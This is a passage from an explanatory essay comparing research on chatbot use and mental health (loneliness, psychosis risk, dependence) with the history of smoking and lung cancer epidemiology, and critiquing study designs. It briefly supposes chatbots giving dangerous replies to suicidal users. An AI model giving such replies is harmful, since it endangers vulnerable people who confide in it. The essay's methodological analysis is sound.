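Zhang and colleagues also report that the companionship gap was wider among intensive users. The gap widened because intensive users with other purposes reported higher well-being (a slope of 0.30), while the slope among companionship users was about zero (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The coefficients therefore don't support the conclusion that more companionship use does more damage. Personal disclosure is more worrying, because companionship users who told their chatbots more reported lower well-being (0.08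 − 0.38 = −0.30). However, people with a lot of distress to disclose would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had no effect. Neither interaction was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship users by how they described their chatbots.

The publicity for the study went further than the data. In *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), one of the researchers says that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. A single survey of current users can't establish that. The article also links intense use by people with small social networks to poor well-being. But in the paper's analysis, the positive link between intense use and well-being was stronger among people with smaller networks.

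Loneliness was also higher among AI companion users in a much larger survey by Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that the survey covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and that 33% had used AI as a companion. It gives no figure for how much lonelier these users were. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% all used AI companions, they would be only about a fifth of companion users, so almost four in five companion users must have had such a friendship.

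Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to use AI, AI affects their social lives, or other circumstances explain the link. Those circumstances could include safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that these were more strongly linked to young people's well-being than their online habits were.

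### Psychosis risk among young adults

Surveys can also cover people with early or mild symptoms, whom the hospital record searches mostly missed. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux recruited 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through a website that pays research participants. They analyzed the answers of 952, of whom 846 had used generative AI. They classified 241 of those users as being at elevated risk of psychosis, based on a standard questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were.

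People who had never used AI had about the same average risk score as people who had. The difference was in intensive use:

| | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
| Start six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 |
| Spend more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (not significant) |
| See AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
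| See AI as a companion | 46.9% | 33.4% | 1.76 |

The abstract says that more than 30 minutes of use was significantly more common among people at elevated risk, but the results show no significant difference in session length. People at elevated risk did use the chatbot more often. Session length matters here because the published cases of AI-associated psychosis would lead us to suspect long, absorbing conversations.

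"Elevated risk" is also much milder than it sounds. More than a quarter of the AI users met the threshold, but only about 25 in 100,000 adults develop psychosis each year, so the great majority of those users will probably never become psychotic. The questionnaire is a screening test, and only a clinician can determine whether someone is at high risk.

Buck and Maheux also asked about delusion-like experiences with AI. For example, 17.8% of the elevated-risk group said they had discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI, compared with 3.6% of the low-risk group. But someone who sees secret messages everywhere will see them in a chatbot too, so the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. People without delusions would also agree with some items. In the low-risk group, 14.7% agreed with a statement that AI is basically a tool for the powerful to gain control over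 everyone else, which is a fairly ordinary political opinion.

### What companies have counted

Companies can observe conversations directly, on a scale no academic survey can match. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, published in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. According to Perlis and colleagues' summary, some people with prolonged daily use showed signs of dependence and reduced social engagement, while briefer use was associated with better well-being. Comparing heavy users with light ones is more informative than a raw count, but dependent people would use ChatGPT heavily whether or not heavy use had caused their dependence.

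In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns* lists two of the company's weekly estimates besides the 0.07% already mentioned for psychosis or mania: 0.15% of users show signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported that month, the three shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups may overlap, so we can't add them up.

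OpenAI's figure of 560,000 counts users who showed signs of psychosis or mania. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes them as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but some may not have wanted help. A manic person might have been using ChatGPT to draft a business plan, for example.

Such small percentages are very sensitive to mistakes. If a detection system wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 healthy users, those errors alone would come to 0.05%, most of the 0.07%. The system would also miss people who are ill but write nothing that reveals it.

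A weekly figure is also little help in estimating how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week. OpenAI's percentages are compatible with either total, though the lower would suggest long illnesses and the higher would suggest brief episodes or false alarms.

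The biggest omission is still the matching rate among non-users, which OpenAI can't get from its logs because non-users have no conversations to analyze. Researchers would have to measure both groups the same way, for example with a questionnaire or medical records. OpenAI could compare the same people's conversations early and late in their use, but people also become more willing to confide over time, and those who quit would drop out of the data.

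### Why one survey cannot show the direction

A comparison group would still not show which came first. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds that 40 of 100 heavy chatbot users are lonely, compared with 180 of the 900 others. That is 40% against 20%, a relative risk of 2. At least three different histories could lead to exactly this result:

| What happened | Lonely among the 100 heavy users, before they began | Lonely among them at the survey |
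|---|---|---|
| Chatbots made people lonely | 20 | 40 |
| Lonely people chose chatbots, which had no effect | 40 | 40 |
| Lonely people chose chatbots, which helped a third of them | 60 | 40 |

In the third history, chatbots did a lot of good, but the survey still makes them look harmful. A larger sample wouldn't help, since a survey of a million people would give the same 40% and 20% with a smaller margin of error. Asking people how lonely they used to be might help a little, but people who are unhappy now may remember the past differently. The survey lacks the information in the middle column, and the reliable way to get it is to ask people how lonely they are before they start using chatbots and again later.

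Several teams have surveyed the same people more than once, with conflicting results. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in which loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots and chatbots seemed to deepen that loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to lower well-being. But *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), by Perlis's team, found no association between AI use and later depressive symptoms.

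## Case-control and cohort studies

To find out whether the people dying of lung cancer were smokers, researchers had to ask them. A *case-control study* compares the past exposure of people who have an illness (the cases) with that of similar people who don't (the controls). This suits a rare disease that takes decades to develop, because researchers can study people who already have it instead of waiting for new cases.

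*The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* describes two German case-control studies, from 1939 and 1943. English-speaking scientists rarely cited them until much later, partly because of the war. In Müller's 1939 study, 3 of 86 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14 of 86 healthy men of similar ages. Thun writes in *When truth is unwelcome* that the two largest and most influential of the five studies published in 1950 were Doll and Hill's in London and Wynder and Graham's in the United States.

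### The London hospital patients

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) describe a study for which twenty London hospitals agreed to notify them of patients admitted with cancer of the lung, stomach, colon or rectum. Four almoners (hospital social workers) visited these patients with a set list of questions. They asked whether the patients had ever smoked, when they had started and stopped, how much they had smoked before falling ill, and whether they inhaled.

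For each lung cancer patient, the almoner also interviewed a patient without cancer of the same sex and five-year age group, in the same hospital at about the same time. If several patients qualified, she had to take the first on the ward list who was well enough to talk, which left her little room to choose. Matching by age and sex was essential because men smoked more than women and also got more lung cancer.

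The hospitals sent 2,370 notifications between April 1948 and October 1949. After Doll and Hill removed people aged 75 or over and those whose diagnosis had already changed, 2,140 patients remained. The almoners did not interview 408 of them, mostly because the patient had gone home, was too ill or had died, but nobody refused. In the end, Doll and Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients with 709 controls, with 649 men and 60 women in each group.

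Doll and Hill counted anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker. The results for men were as follows:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| Men without cancer | 622 | 27 |

Non-smokers were far rarer among the cancer patients (0.3%) than among the other patients (4.2%). The percentages of smokers, 99.7% and 95.8%, are close because almost every man in the hospital smoked, whatever his illness. Researchers usually express the difference between the groups as an odds ratio.

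We can't calculate a smoker's risk of lung cancer from this table, because half the men in it have the disease only because Doll and Hill recruited equal numbers. We can calculate the odds of having smoked in each group:

- odds among men with lung cancer = 647 ÷ 2 = 323.5
- odds among men without cancer = 622 ÷ 27 = 23.0
- odds ratio = 323.5 ÷ 23.0 ≈ 14

Since lung cancer is rare in any one year, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so smokers were getting the disease at about 14 times the rate of non-smokers. Doll and Hill never printed this number. They reported instead that chance would produce such a difference less than once in a million times. Thun notes that the methods for calculating and interpreting odds ratios did not exist yet.

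The men's odds ratio of 14 is imprecise because it depends heavily on the only two non-smokers among the male cancer patients. If there had been four, it would have been 7. A modern 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to about 60, so the study was very good evidence of a link but couldn't show precisely how strong it was. For women the odds ratio was about 2.5 (41 smokers among 60 patients, 28 among 60 controls). Few of the women smoked heavily, and many had started recently.

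Among male smokers, those with lung cancer also smoked more heavily, with 26.0% smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls. Doll and Hill estimated the relative risk at each level of smoking by assuming that the patients without lung cancer who lived in Greater London smoked like other Londoners. The estimates were about 6 for people who smoked three cigarettes a day, 19 for ten, 26 for twenty and 49 for thirty-five. Doll and Hill called these figures speculative. Lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than controls to say that they inhaled (61.6% against 67.2%), which didn't fit the other results. Doll and Hill could not explain this, but accepted the finding for the time being.

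Wynder and Graham had found much the same in America a few months earlier. Of 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers and 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. Among other male hospital patients, after adjustment for age, 14.6% were non-smokers and 19.1% smoked more than 20 a day. The percentages of non-smokers give an odds ratio of about 13 for smoking. Thun puts it at nearly 7, presumably because he groups the smokers differently, but considers even that too high to dismiss as bias. The design was so unfamiliar that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had hesitated to publish a smaller study by Morton Levin and colleagues. The journal printed both papers in the same issue after it received Wynder and Graham's, which had similar results and a famous surgeon as co-author.

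### Memory, interviewers and the choice of controls

Doll and Hill had hoped to keep the almoners from knowing which cancer each patient had, but this proved impossible because the diagnosis was on the form or a nurse mentioned it. An almoner who suspected that smoking caused lung cancer could have questioned the lung cancer patients more closely or rounded their answers up.

Doll and Hill could check whether the almoners had inflated the answers of supposed lung cancer patients, because 209 patients who were thought to have lung cancer when interviewed turned out not to have it. If the almoners had inflated the answers, these 209 should also have looked like heavy smokers. But only 8% of them smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 25% of the patients who did have lung cancer and 10% of the other patients without it. After Doll and Hill allowed for age and sex, the smoking habits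 of the 209 did not differ significantly from those of the other patients without lung cancer.

Patients may also have misremembered how much they smoked. Mendes, in *The Study That Helped Spur the U.S. Stop-Smoking Movement*, explains that people with lung cancer might overestimate their smoking and people without it might underestimate theirs. Doll and Hill interviewed 50 controls again at least six months later and found that their answers had shifted somewhat but were reliable enough to show large differences. Such errors usually make a link look weaker if they are equally common in both groups. They can create a false link only if the two groups misremember differently. But patients with other chest diseases, who had just as much reason to think about their smoking, reported ordinary smoking habits. And for bad memory alone to explain the result in men, about 25 of the 27 controls who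 said they had never smoked regularly would have had to be wrong, which is unlikely because few people forget that they smoked, even if they forget how much.

The choice of controls was harder to defend. If hospital patients with other illnesses smoked unusually little compared with the general public, lung cancer patients would look like heavy smokers by comparison. Doll and Hill compared patients with five broad types of disease and found no significant differences in how much they smoked. Because more of the lung cancer patients than the controls came from outside London, they also repeated the analysis with 98 patients and 98 controls from district hospitals, all Londoners. Two of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with nine of the controls. Later research showed that smoking also causes heart disease and many other illnesses, so hospital controls may well have smoked more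 than the general public, which would make the odds ratio too low rather than too high.

These checks were good but did not satisfy everyone. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a statement he made as Surgeon General, Burney (1959) recalls the criticism that studies that look backward are subject to "unavoidable bias". The critics wanted researchers to record people's smoking first and then see who died.

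### Following smokers forward

In a *cohort study*, people describe their habits before anyone knows who will fall ill, so a later diagnosis can't affect what they report. Researchers don't need to pick separate controls, since smokers and non-smokers come from the same list of people. A cohort study also gives rates of disease, which a case-control study usually can't.

A cohort study needs an enormous number of participants. Doll and Hill had found 709 lung cancer patients in a year and a half by going to hospitals. When they instead followed about 40,000 British doctors, they recorded 84 lung cancer deaths among the men in four and a half years.

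They had sent the doctors a short questionnaire in 1951. Doll, Peto and colleagues (2004), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, explain that doctors seemed likely to describe their smoking accurately but were chosen mainly because they were easy to trace, since they had to stay on the medical register to practice. Two thirds replied, including 34,439 men. The first results, in 1954, confirmed that smokers had more lung cancer, and fuller results followed in 1956.

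In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society recruited 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 in early 1952, with the help of 22,000 volunteers. As Mendes describes it, each volunteer kept track of five to ten men and periodically marked them as "alive", "dead" or "don't know". Hammond and Horn then obtained the death certificates. Both had been heavy cigarette smokers, and by the time they presented their first results in 1954 both had switched to pipes. (They later concluded that pipes cause cancer too.)

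Both studies found that lung cancer deaths rose with the amount smoked. The figures below are from Burney. The American figures include only deaths where a tissue sample had confirmed the cancer, and they exclude adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer then thought to be less closely related to smoking.

| British doctors | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 a year | American men | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 a year |
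|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 7 | Never smoked | 3.4 |
| Light smokers | 47 | Less than half a pack a day | 51.4 |
| Moderate smokers | 86 | Half a pack to one pack | 59.3 |
| Heavy smokers | 166 | One to two packs | 143.9 |
| | | More than two packs | 217.3 |

This steady rise is a *dose-response* pattern. The highest American rate is 64 times the lowest, but the lowest is based on only four deaths. If we count every lung cancer death, the rate was 127.2 among men who had smoked only cigarettes and 12.8 among men who had never smoked, a relative risk of 10. A third cohort, of 249,000 holders of US government life insurance, also had a relative risk of about 10. The three groups of men were recruited in different ways, and their relative risks were all roughly as large as the studies of hospital patients had suggested.

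Lung cancer death rates were also lower among men who had quit. Among American men who smoked less than a pack a day, the rate was 57.6 per 100,000 for those who still smoked and 8.3 for those who had stopped at least ten years earlier. Among men who smoked a pack or more, the rates were about 157 and 60.5, respectively. The statistician Ronald Fisher and the physician Joseph Berkson still argued that smokers might differ from non-smokers in some inborn way. Following people forward in a cohort study can't by itself rule this out.

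Cohort studies also revealed harms that nobody had set out to study. A case-control study of lung cancer can find only causes of lung cancer, but a cohort study can count deaths from every cause. By the end of Hammond and Horn's study, 7,316 regular cigarette smokers had died, 2,665 more than would have died at the non-smokers' rate. Coronary disease accounted for 52.1% of these extra deaths and lung cancer for only 13.5%. This is a strong reason for chatbot studies to measure several outcomes, both good and bad, in the same people. A study that recruits only people in crisis can't show whether a chatbot made many other people less lonely.

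The doctors' study went on for fifty years. Among men born between 1900 and 1930, those who kept smoking cigarettes died about ten years younger on average than lifelong non-smokers, according to Doll and colleagues. Quitting at 60 gained back about three years, at 50 six, at 40 nine, and at 30 nearly all ten. There were 218 lung cancer deaths among the continuing smokers, compared with 13.7 expected at non-smokers' death rates. The ratio of 16 is close to the 14 found in the original hospital study.

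Even this study had a problem with reverse causation. Men who quit smoking between the ages of 55 and 64 were somewhat more likely to die in those years than men who kept smoking, because some had quit when they became ill. Data from those years alone could have made quitting look dangerous. Studies of people who give up chatbots could go wrong in the same way, since someone may delete an app because it has started to make them miserable, or because they are too depressed to bother with it.

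### Why the first answers came so quickly

Hammond and Horn expected to need at least three years of follow-up to estimate the death rate from lung cancer accurately, but they published after about 20 months. The doctors' study also produced its first results in under three years, although lung cancer usually appears decades after the first cigarette.

The cohort studies could be short because many participants had already smoked for decades when they enrolled. A man of 60 who joined Hammond and Horn's study in 1952 might have smoked since the First World War, and his tumor might already have been growing.

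If researchers had recruited 18-year-olds who had just started to smoke, they would have seen almost no lung cancer for decades. The British doctors who smoked had typically begun at about 18. Doll and colleagues' figures give a lung cancer death rate among continuing smokers of 0.6 per 1,000 a year at ages 45 to 54, 1.8 at 55 to 64, and 6.2 at 65 to 74. The 18-year-olds would therefore have taken about thirty years to reach even the lowest of these rates.

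The early results understated the total damage, even though participants had smoked for years. In the 1950s, cigarette smokers aged 70 to 89 in the doctors' study had a death rate only 16% higher than non-smokers of the same age. By the 1990s, the death rate for smokers in that age group was nearly three times that of non-smokers. The older men in the 1950s were born around 1875 and were already adults when cigarettes became common, while most of the older smokers in the 1990s had smoked heavily since youth. As late as the 1980s, researchers greatly underestimated how many lifelong smokers cigarettes would kill.

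Chatbot researchers can also save time by recruiting people who are already long-term users, but even those who have used ChatGPT since it came out have had only about four years of exposure. If isolation or depression takes two years to develop, a study of these users could find it soon, but if it takes fifteen, nobody has been exposed for long enough, and recruiting more people wouldn't help. A sample of four-year users would also miss people who felt worse and quit in the first month, so the study would have to look for former users as well.

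### Studies that follow chatbot users

Cohort studies can also supply what one-time surveys of chatbot users lack, a record of how people were doing earlier.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed the same people four times over 12 months in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia. As Hedrih describes the study, the surveys were four months apart, and 2,149 people completed at least one. Half were British, and the average age was 40. Each time, people reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the past four months. Social use could mean seeking company or having regular conversations, but also asking for advice on a life decision. Between 26% and 30% had done so.

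Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection. They then tested whether loneliness in one survey predicted chatbot use in the next, and the reverse. The results depended on the measure:

| | Emotional isolation (single question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Did lonelier people later use chatbots more? | Yes | Yes |
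| Did people who used chatbots more later feel lonelier? | Yes | No significant effect |

The top row is more reliable because both measures agree. Loneliness seems to lead people to use chatbots, so at least part of the loneliness gap in one-time surveys probably existed before people started using them.

The bottom row is the evidence for harm, and it is hard to interpret. Social chatbot use could make people *feel* more isolated without changing how connected they are, at least within four months. Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, so a real effect might take longer to show up in it. But a bad week can easily sway people's answers to a single question, and a researcher who tests several relationships will sometimes find one by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

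A third factor that changes over time could also produce the link between chatbot use and later isolation. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house, becoming a parent, going through a breakup and starting a relationship. A breakup tended to lower social connection four months later but did not increase chatbot use, so breakups probably don't explain the link in this sample. Slower changes are harder to detect. If a friendship cools over a year, someone may start chatting with ChatGPT in the spring and only admit to feeling isolated in the summer.

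Another problem is that only 979 of the 2,149 participants (46%) completed all four surveys. In the doctors' study, Doll and colleagues knew whether 99.2% of the men they tried to follow to the end were alive or dead. Deaths are recorded even for men who never returned a questionnaire, but loneliness can be scored only for people who fill in the survey. If the loneliest users dropped out, the study would understate harm, and if people who felt better lost interest, it would overstate harm.

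In other repeated surveys, discussed earlier, neither Huang and colleagues nor Perlis's team found that AI use or dependence predicted later depression. These results are evidence against a large average effect on depression over the periods studied. They are weaker evidence about using chatbots intensively as companions, because an average over mostly casual users could hide serious harm or large benefit to a few.

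### An early signal of problematic use

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, asked which users later have problematic use, meaning use that they find hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of their lives. They followed up with participants in a five-week experiment from the summer of 2024, described in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues. At the end of the experiment, in August 2024, the participants had rated their reasons for using AI. A year later, 114 of the original 149 completed a questionnaire on problematic use.

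People with stronger reasons of any kind, whether escape from problems, company, entertainment or getting things done, tended to have higher scores a year later. Each additional standard deviation of overall motivation was associated with a score 0.37 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had given any social reason scored about half a point higher than those who had given none.

But very few of them had a serious problem. The average score was 1.62, where 1 means strongly disagreeing with every statement about problematic use. Only seven people scored above the midpoint, and none averaged "somewhat agree" or higher. So the study mostly compares people with no problem to people with a slight one.

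It also didn't measure problematic use at the start. Someone with a high score in 2025 may already have had one in 2024, in which case their reasons for using AI did not come before the problem. Suh and colleagues had measured dependence earlier, but with a different questionnaire.

Suh and colleagues found that using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the association between social motivation and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22%. I would not read too much into the difference, because their measures of emotional use and problematic use partly overlap. Both came from the same survey, and the scale on which the researchers based their measure of problematic use includes an item about turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Someone who agrees that they use AI "to manage my feelings" will tend to agree with that item as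 well.

The same paper also reports results on loneliness, although Suh and colleagues did not design the study around them. Loneliness at the start had almost no correlation with problematic use a year later (0.03), but loneliness at the follow-up was correlated with it (0.29). We would expect this pattern if problematic use made people lonelier, but also if people whose lives had got worse during the year became both lonelier and more attached to a chatbot. With 114 people, the true value of the first correlation could be as high as 0.2, so the difference between the two may be partly chance.

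Of the 35 people who did not return, 74% had reported a mental health condition at the start, compared with 47% of those who returned. The dropouts had not been more dependent on AI than the others, but losing them was a problem because people with existing conditions are especially important to a study of psychological harm.

### Replika users on Reddit

Researchers can also look for changes in people without surveying them. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 Reddit users who talked about Replika, a companion app. Yunhao Yuan, Talayeh Aledavood and colleagues compared these users' posts from the year before they first mentioned using Replika with their posts from the year after, then compared the changes with those in groups of similar users.

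Replika users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts. They were also increasingly about relationships. The same study also contains evidence of comfort. In interviews with 18 users of AI companions, people described the app as a place to open up and to practice difficult conversations, such as one with a supervisor at work.

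The university calls this one of the first causal, long-term studies of the question. The comparison groups make it stronger than a before-and-after count because they account for changes that affected all Reddit users, such as a year of bad news. But many of the people interviewed had turned to an AI companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup. If a user downloads Replika the week after a divorce, their posts will be sadder over the following year with or without Replika. A comparison user with a similar posting history but no divorce would not show the same decline. Researchers would need comparison users who had gone through a similar loss at a similar time, which Reddit posts don't always reveal.

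The date of a person's first mention of Replika is also a weak measure of when they started using it. They may first mention it months later, or when they become unhappy enough to write about it. And people who join discussions about AI companions will write about loneliness more often simply because that is what people discuss there. The study of doctors avoided this problem by counting deaths, which don't depend on what people choose to discuss.

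### What a case-control study of chatbots would involve

A case-control study would be far quicker than a cohort study for psychosis and suicide attempts, because both are rare. The hospital record searches described earlier were not case-control studies, because nobody asked the same questions of comparable people who were well.

A proper study would recruit every patient with a first episode of psychosis at a set of clinics, whether or not anyone had mentioned a chatbot. The controls could be people of the same age and sex from the same family doctors' lists. Other psychiatric patients would be easier to find but might be poor controls. If depressed people use chatbots more than average, for whatever reason, using them as controls would make the psychotic patients' use look normal, much as including heart patients who smoked among the controls made lung cancer patients' smoking look less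 unusual.

Researchers would then ask both groups for their dated chat histories. These are potentially much better than memory, since they record the time, length and content of every conversation. They are also much more private than the number of cigarettes someone smokes, and some people will refuse to share them or will have deleted them. Raters should not know which conversations came from patients, and should see only those from before the first symptoms. Once a person is becoming manic and has stopped sleeping, eight hours a night with a chatbot may be a symptom. Doll and Hill asked about smoking before the onset of the illness for a similar reason.

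Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 300 patients and 15 of 300 controls turn out to have been heavy users:

odds ratio = (30 ÷ 270) ÷ (15 ÷ 285) ≈ 2.1

This finding would be important, but much more fragile than Doll and Hill's. Suppose the study relied on memory, and 45 people in each group had been heavy users. If all the heavy users among the patients remembered their use but a third of those among the controls forgot, the odds ratio would be 1.6 even if heavy use had no effect. A modest difference in recall could not have produced an odds ratio of 14.

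Another version, the *case-crossover study*, needs no separate controls. It compares each patient's chatbot use just before the crisis with their use at an earlier time, such as the same days of the week two months before. People who used the chatbot heavily in both periods, or in neither, don't affect the estimate. If 60 patients were heavy users only in the week before the crisis and 20 only in the earlier week, the odds ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. Since everyone is compared with themselves, inherited risk, childhood and personality can't explain the difference.

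Anything that changed between the two weeks can still bias the comparison. The woman in California, for example, was already badly short of sleep when she began asking ChatGPT about her dead brother. Researchers running a case-crossover study would find heavy use just before her crisis and, unless they also measured sleep, would attribute the effects of her lost sleep to the chatbot. Chatbot use is also growing, so many people would be heavier users in the later week even if they were well. Researchers could correct for that by measuring how much use grew among healthy people between the same two dates.

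For suicide attempts, which have an exact date, the comparison could cover days or even hours. But people may turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal, so even if it talked many of them out of an attempt, the attempts that did happen would still follow heavy use. Reading the conversations would help, because a study could then compare patients who received dangerous replies with those who received good ones. The design doesn't work for slow harms, such as gradually losing touch with friends over two years, because there is no crisis date and so no preceding week to examine.

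## Could another cause explain the link

The statistician Ronald Fisher, who pioneered randomized experiments, agreed that smokers got more lung cancer than non-smokers but doubted that smoking was the reason. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he borrows an example from his colleague Udny Yule, who noted that Britain had many divorces in years when it imported many apples. When two things go together, one may cause the other, or something else may cause both. Randomly assigning people to smoke or not would remove this doubt, because their genes or early illness could not affect which group they were in.

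Fisher accepted that researchers couldn't make a thousand teenagers smoke thirty cigarettes a day and forbid another thousand to smoke, but he blamed them for repeating the same kind of study instead of testing other explanations. Hansard (1957), the record of the British Parliament, describes him as a scientific consultant to a tobacco manufacturers' committee, but we can judge his arguments on their merits.

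### Fisher's explanations

Fisher suggested in letters to the *British Medical Journal*, *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), that early disease might lead people to smoke. He thought the lungs could be chronically inflamed for fifteen years before a tumor appeared, and that someone with this slight irritation might smoke for comfort. Fifteen years is too short to explain why people started smoking, because the British doctors who smoked had typically started at about 18, and lung cancer was still rare among them at 50. Early disease could at most explain why some smokers smoked more as they got older.

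Fisher thought it more likely that some people inherited both a taste for cigarettes and a tendency to get lung cancer. Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer, so he expected people with different genes to differ too. To find out whether genes also influence smoking, he compared identical twins with non-identical ones. *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958) reports that smoking habits were distinctly different in 12 of 51 pairs of identical German twins (24%), compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs (52%).

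A columnist in the *New Scientist* objected that identical twins might copy each other more. Fisher answered in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with data from the psychiatrist Eliot Slater on female twins, some of whom had grown up apart. Identical twins had similar smoking habits in 23 of the 27 pairs separated at or soon after birth, and in 21 of the 26 pairs raised together. The numbers are small, but they favor Fisher's explanation over the columnist's. However, Fisher had shown only that genes influence smoking, and he had no evidence that the same genes cause lung cancer.

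Genes also couldn't explain why lung cancer had become so much more common in fifty years. Fisher conceded this, but said that smoking couldn't explain it either, because lung cancer was rising faster in men while smoking was rising faster in women. This was one of his worst arguments, because he ignored the decades between the first cigarette and the tumor. The epidemic among women did arrive later. The physicist P. R. J. Burch still defended a version of the argument in a letter about his book *The Biology of Cancer* (1977), writing that the recorded death rates of men and women had risen at nearly the same time, although women had taken up cigarettes some thirty years later. The death rate among women kept rising until about 2000, long after it had peaked among men.

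According to *Causation, mediation and explanation*, the rise in lung cancer effectively refuted Fisher's hypothesis. That goes a little too far, because one cause could explain the rise and another could explain why smokers get the disease more often than non-smokers. But Fisher would then need two unknown causes, while smoking alone could explain both facts.

The most awkward evidence Fisher raised against Doll and Hill came from their own hospital study, in which lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than other patients to say they inhaled. In *Inhaling* (1959), he compared men who smoked similar amounts. If inhalers had been as likely to have cancer as non-inhalers, there should have been about 445 inhalers among the male cancer patients, but there were only 399. Fisher asked sarcastically why nobody had told the public that inhaling prevents cancer. He didn't believe it does,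 but he argued that anyone who took the link with smoking as proof of a cause should treat the link with inhaling the same way.

Fisher was right to say that this needed an explanation and to complain that Doll and Hill had not asked the 40,000 doctors in their next study whether they inhaled. Four other case-control studies later found more lung cancer among inhalers, although the difference was smaller among heavy smokers.

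### Berkson's objection

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, was suspicious of the link because smokers had higher death rates from so many diseases. Burney quotes three explanations that Berkson thought possible. The studies might have been biased in whom they included and how they recorded smoking and causes of death. Non-smokers might be "biologically self-protective", meaning that they resist disease in general. Or smoking might speed up aging, so that a smoker of 50 had the death rate of an older non-smoker. If this third explanation were true, smoking would still contribute to early deaths of every kind.

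Berkson was also unimpressed that all the studies agreed. *Surgeons General's Reports on Smoking and Cancer* (Hickey and Allen, 1983), a letter defending Fisher's genetic hypothesis, quotes Berkson's warning that "undeviating consistency" is sometimes a sign of a spurious correlation. He was right that a flaw in a method can distort the results of every study that uses it, as later happened with hormone therapy.

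Jerome Cornfield and colleagues tested the idea that unusually healthy non-smokers had joined the studies. Zwahlen (2009) explains in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* that if smoking were harmless, smokers' and non-smokers' death rates should have moved closer together as the initial difference in health wore off. Instead, the link with lung cancer became stronger. Among the American life insurance holders, smokers' relative risk was 9.9 after three years and 12.0 after six.

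Smokers' death rate from all causes was about 1.7 times that of non-smokers, but their lung cancer rate was about ten times as high. Better general health among non-smokers is unlikely to explain both figures, because it should protect against most diseases to a similar degree. Even if bias had caused the entire difference in overall death rates, most of the excess in lung cancer would have remained.

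Berkson was right that smoking was linked to many diseases, but he drew the wrong conclusion, because smoking does cause heart disease and many other illnesses. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Identifying the environmental causes of disease* (2007) concludes that a link with one specific disease can strengthen the case for a cause, but that links with many diseases shouldn't rule one out. According to *Skepticism, statistical methods, and the cigarette* (2004), a substantial number of senior biostatisticians and epidemiologists besides Berkson and Fisher also had concerns about the evidence in the early 1950s.

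### How common a hidden cause would have to be

In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues worked out what Fisher's hidden cause would have to be like. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that some factor X, such as a gene, is the real cause of lung cancer. Call the risk of people without X 1, and the risk of people with X *k*. If a share *p₁* of smokers have X, the average risk among smokers is:

(1 − p₁) × 1 + p₁ × k = 1 + p₁(k − 1)

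The same formula works for non-smokers, with their own share *p₀*. If we divide one by the other, we get the relative risk that a study would find even though smoking did nothing:

apparent relative risk = [1 + p₁(k − 1)] ÷ [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

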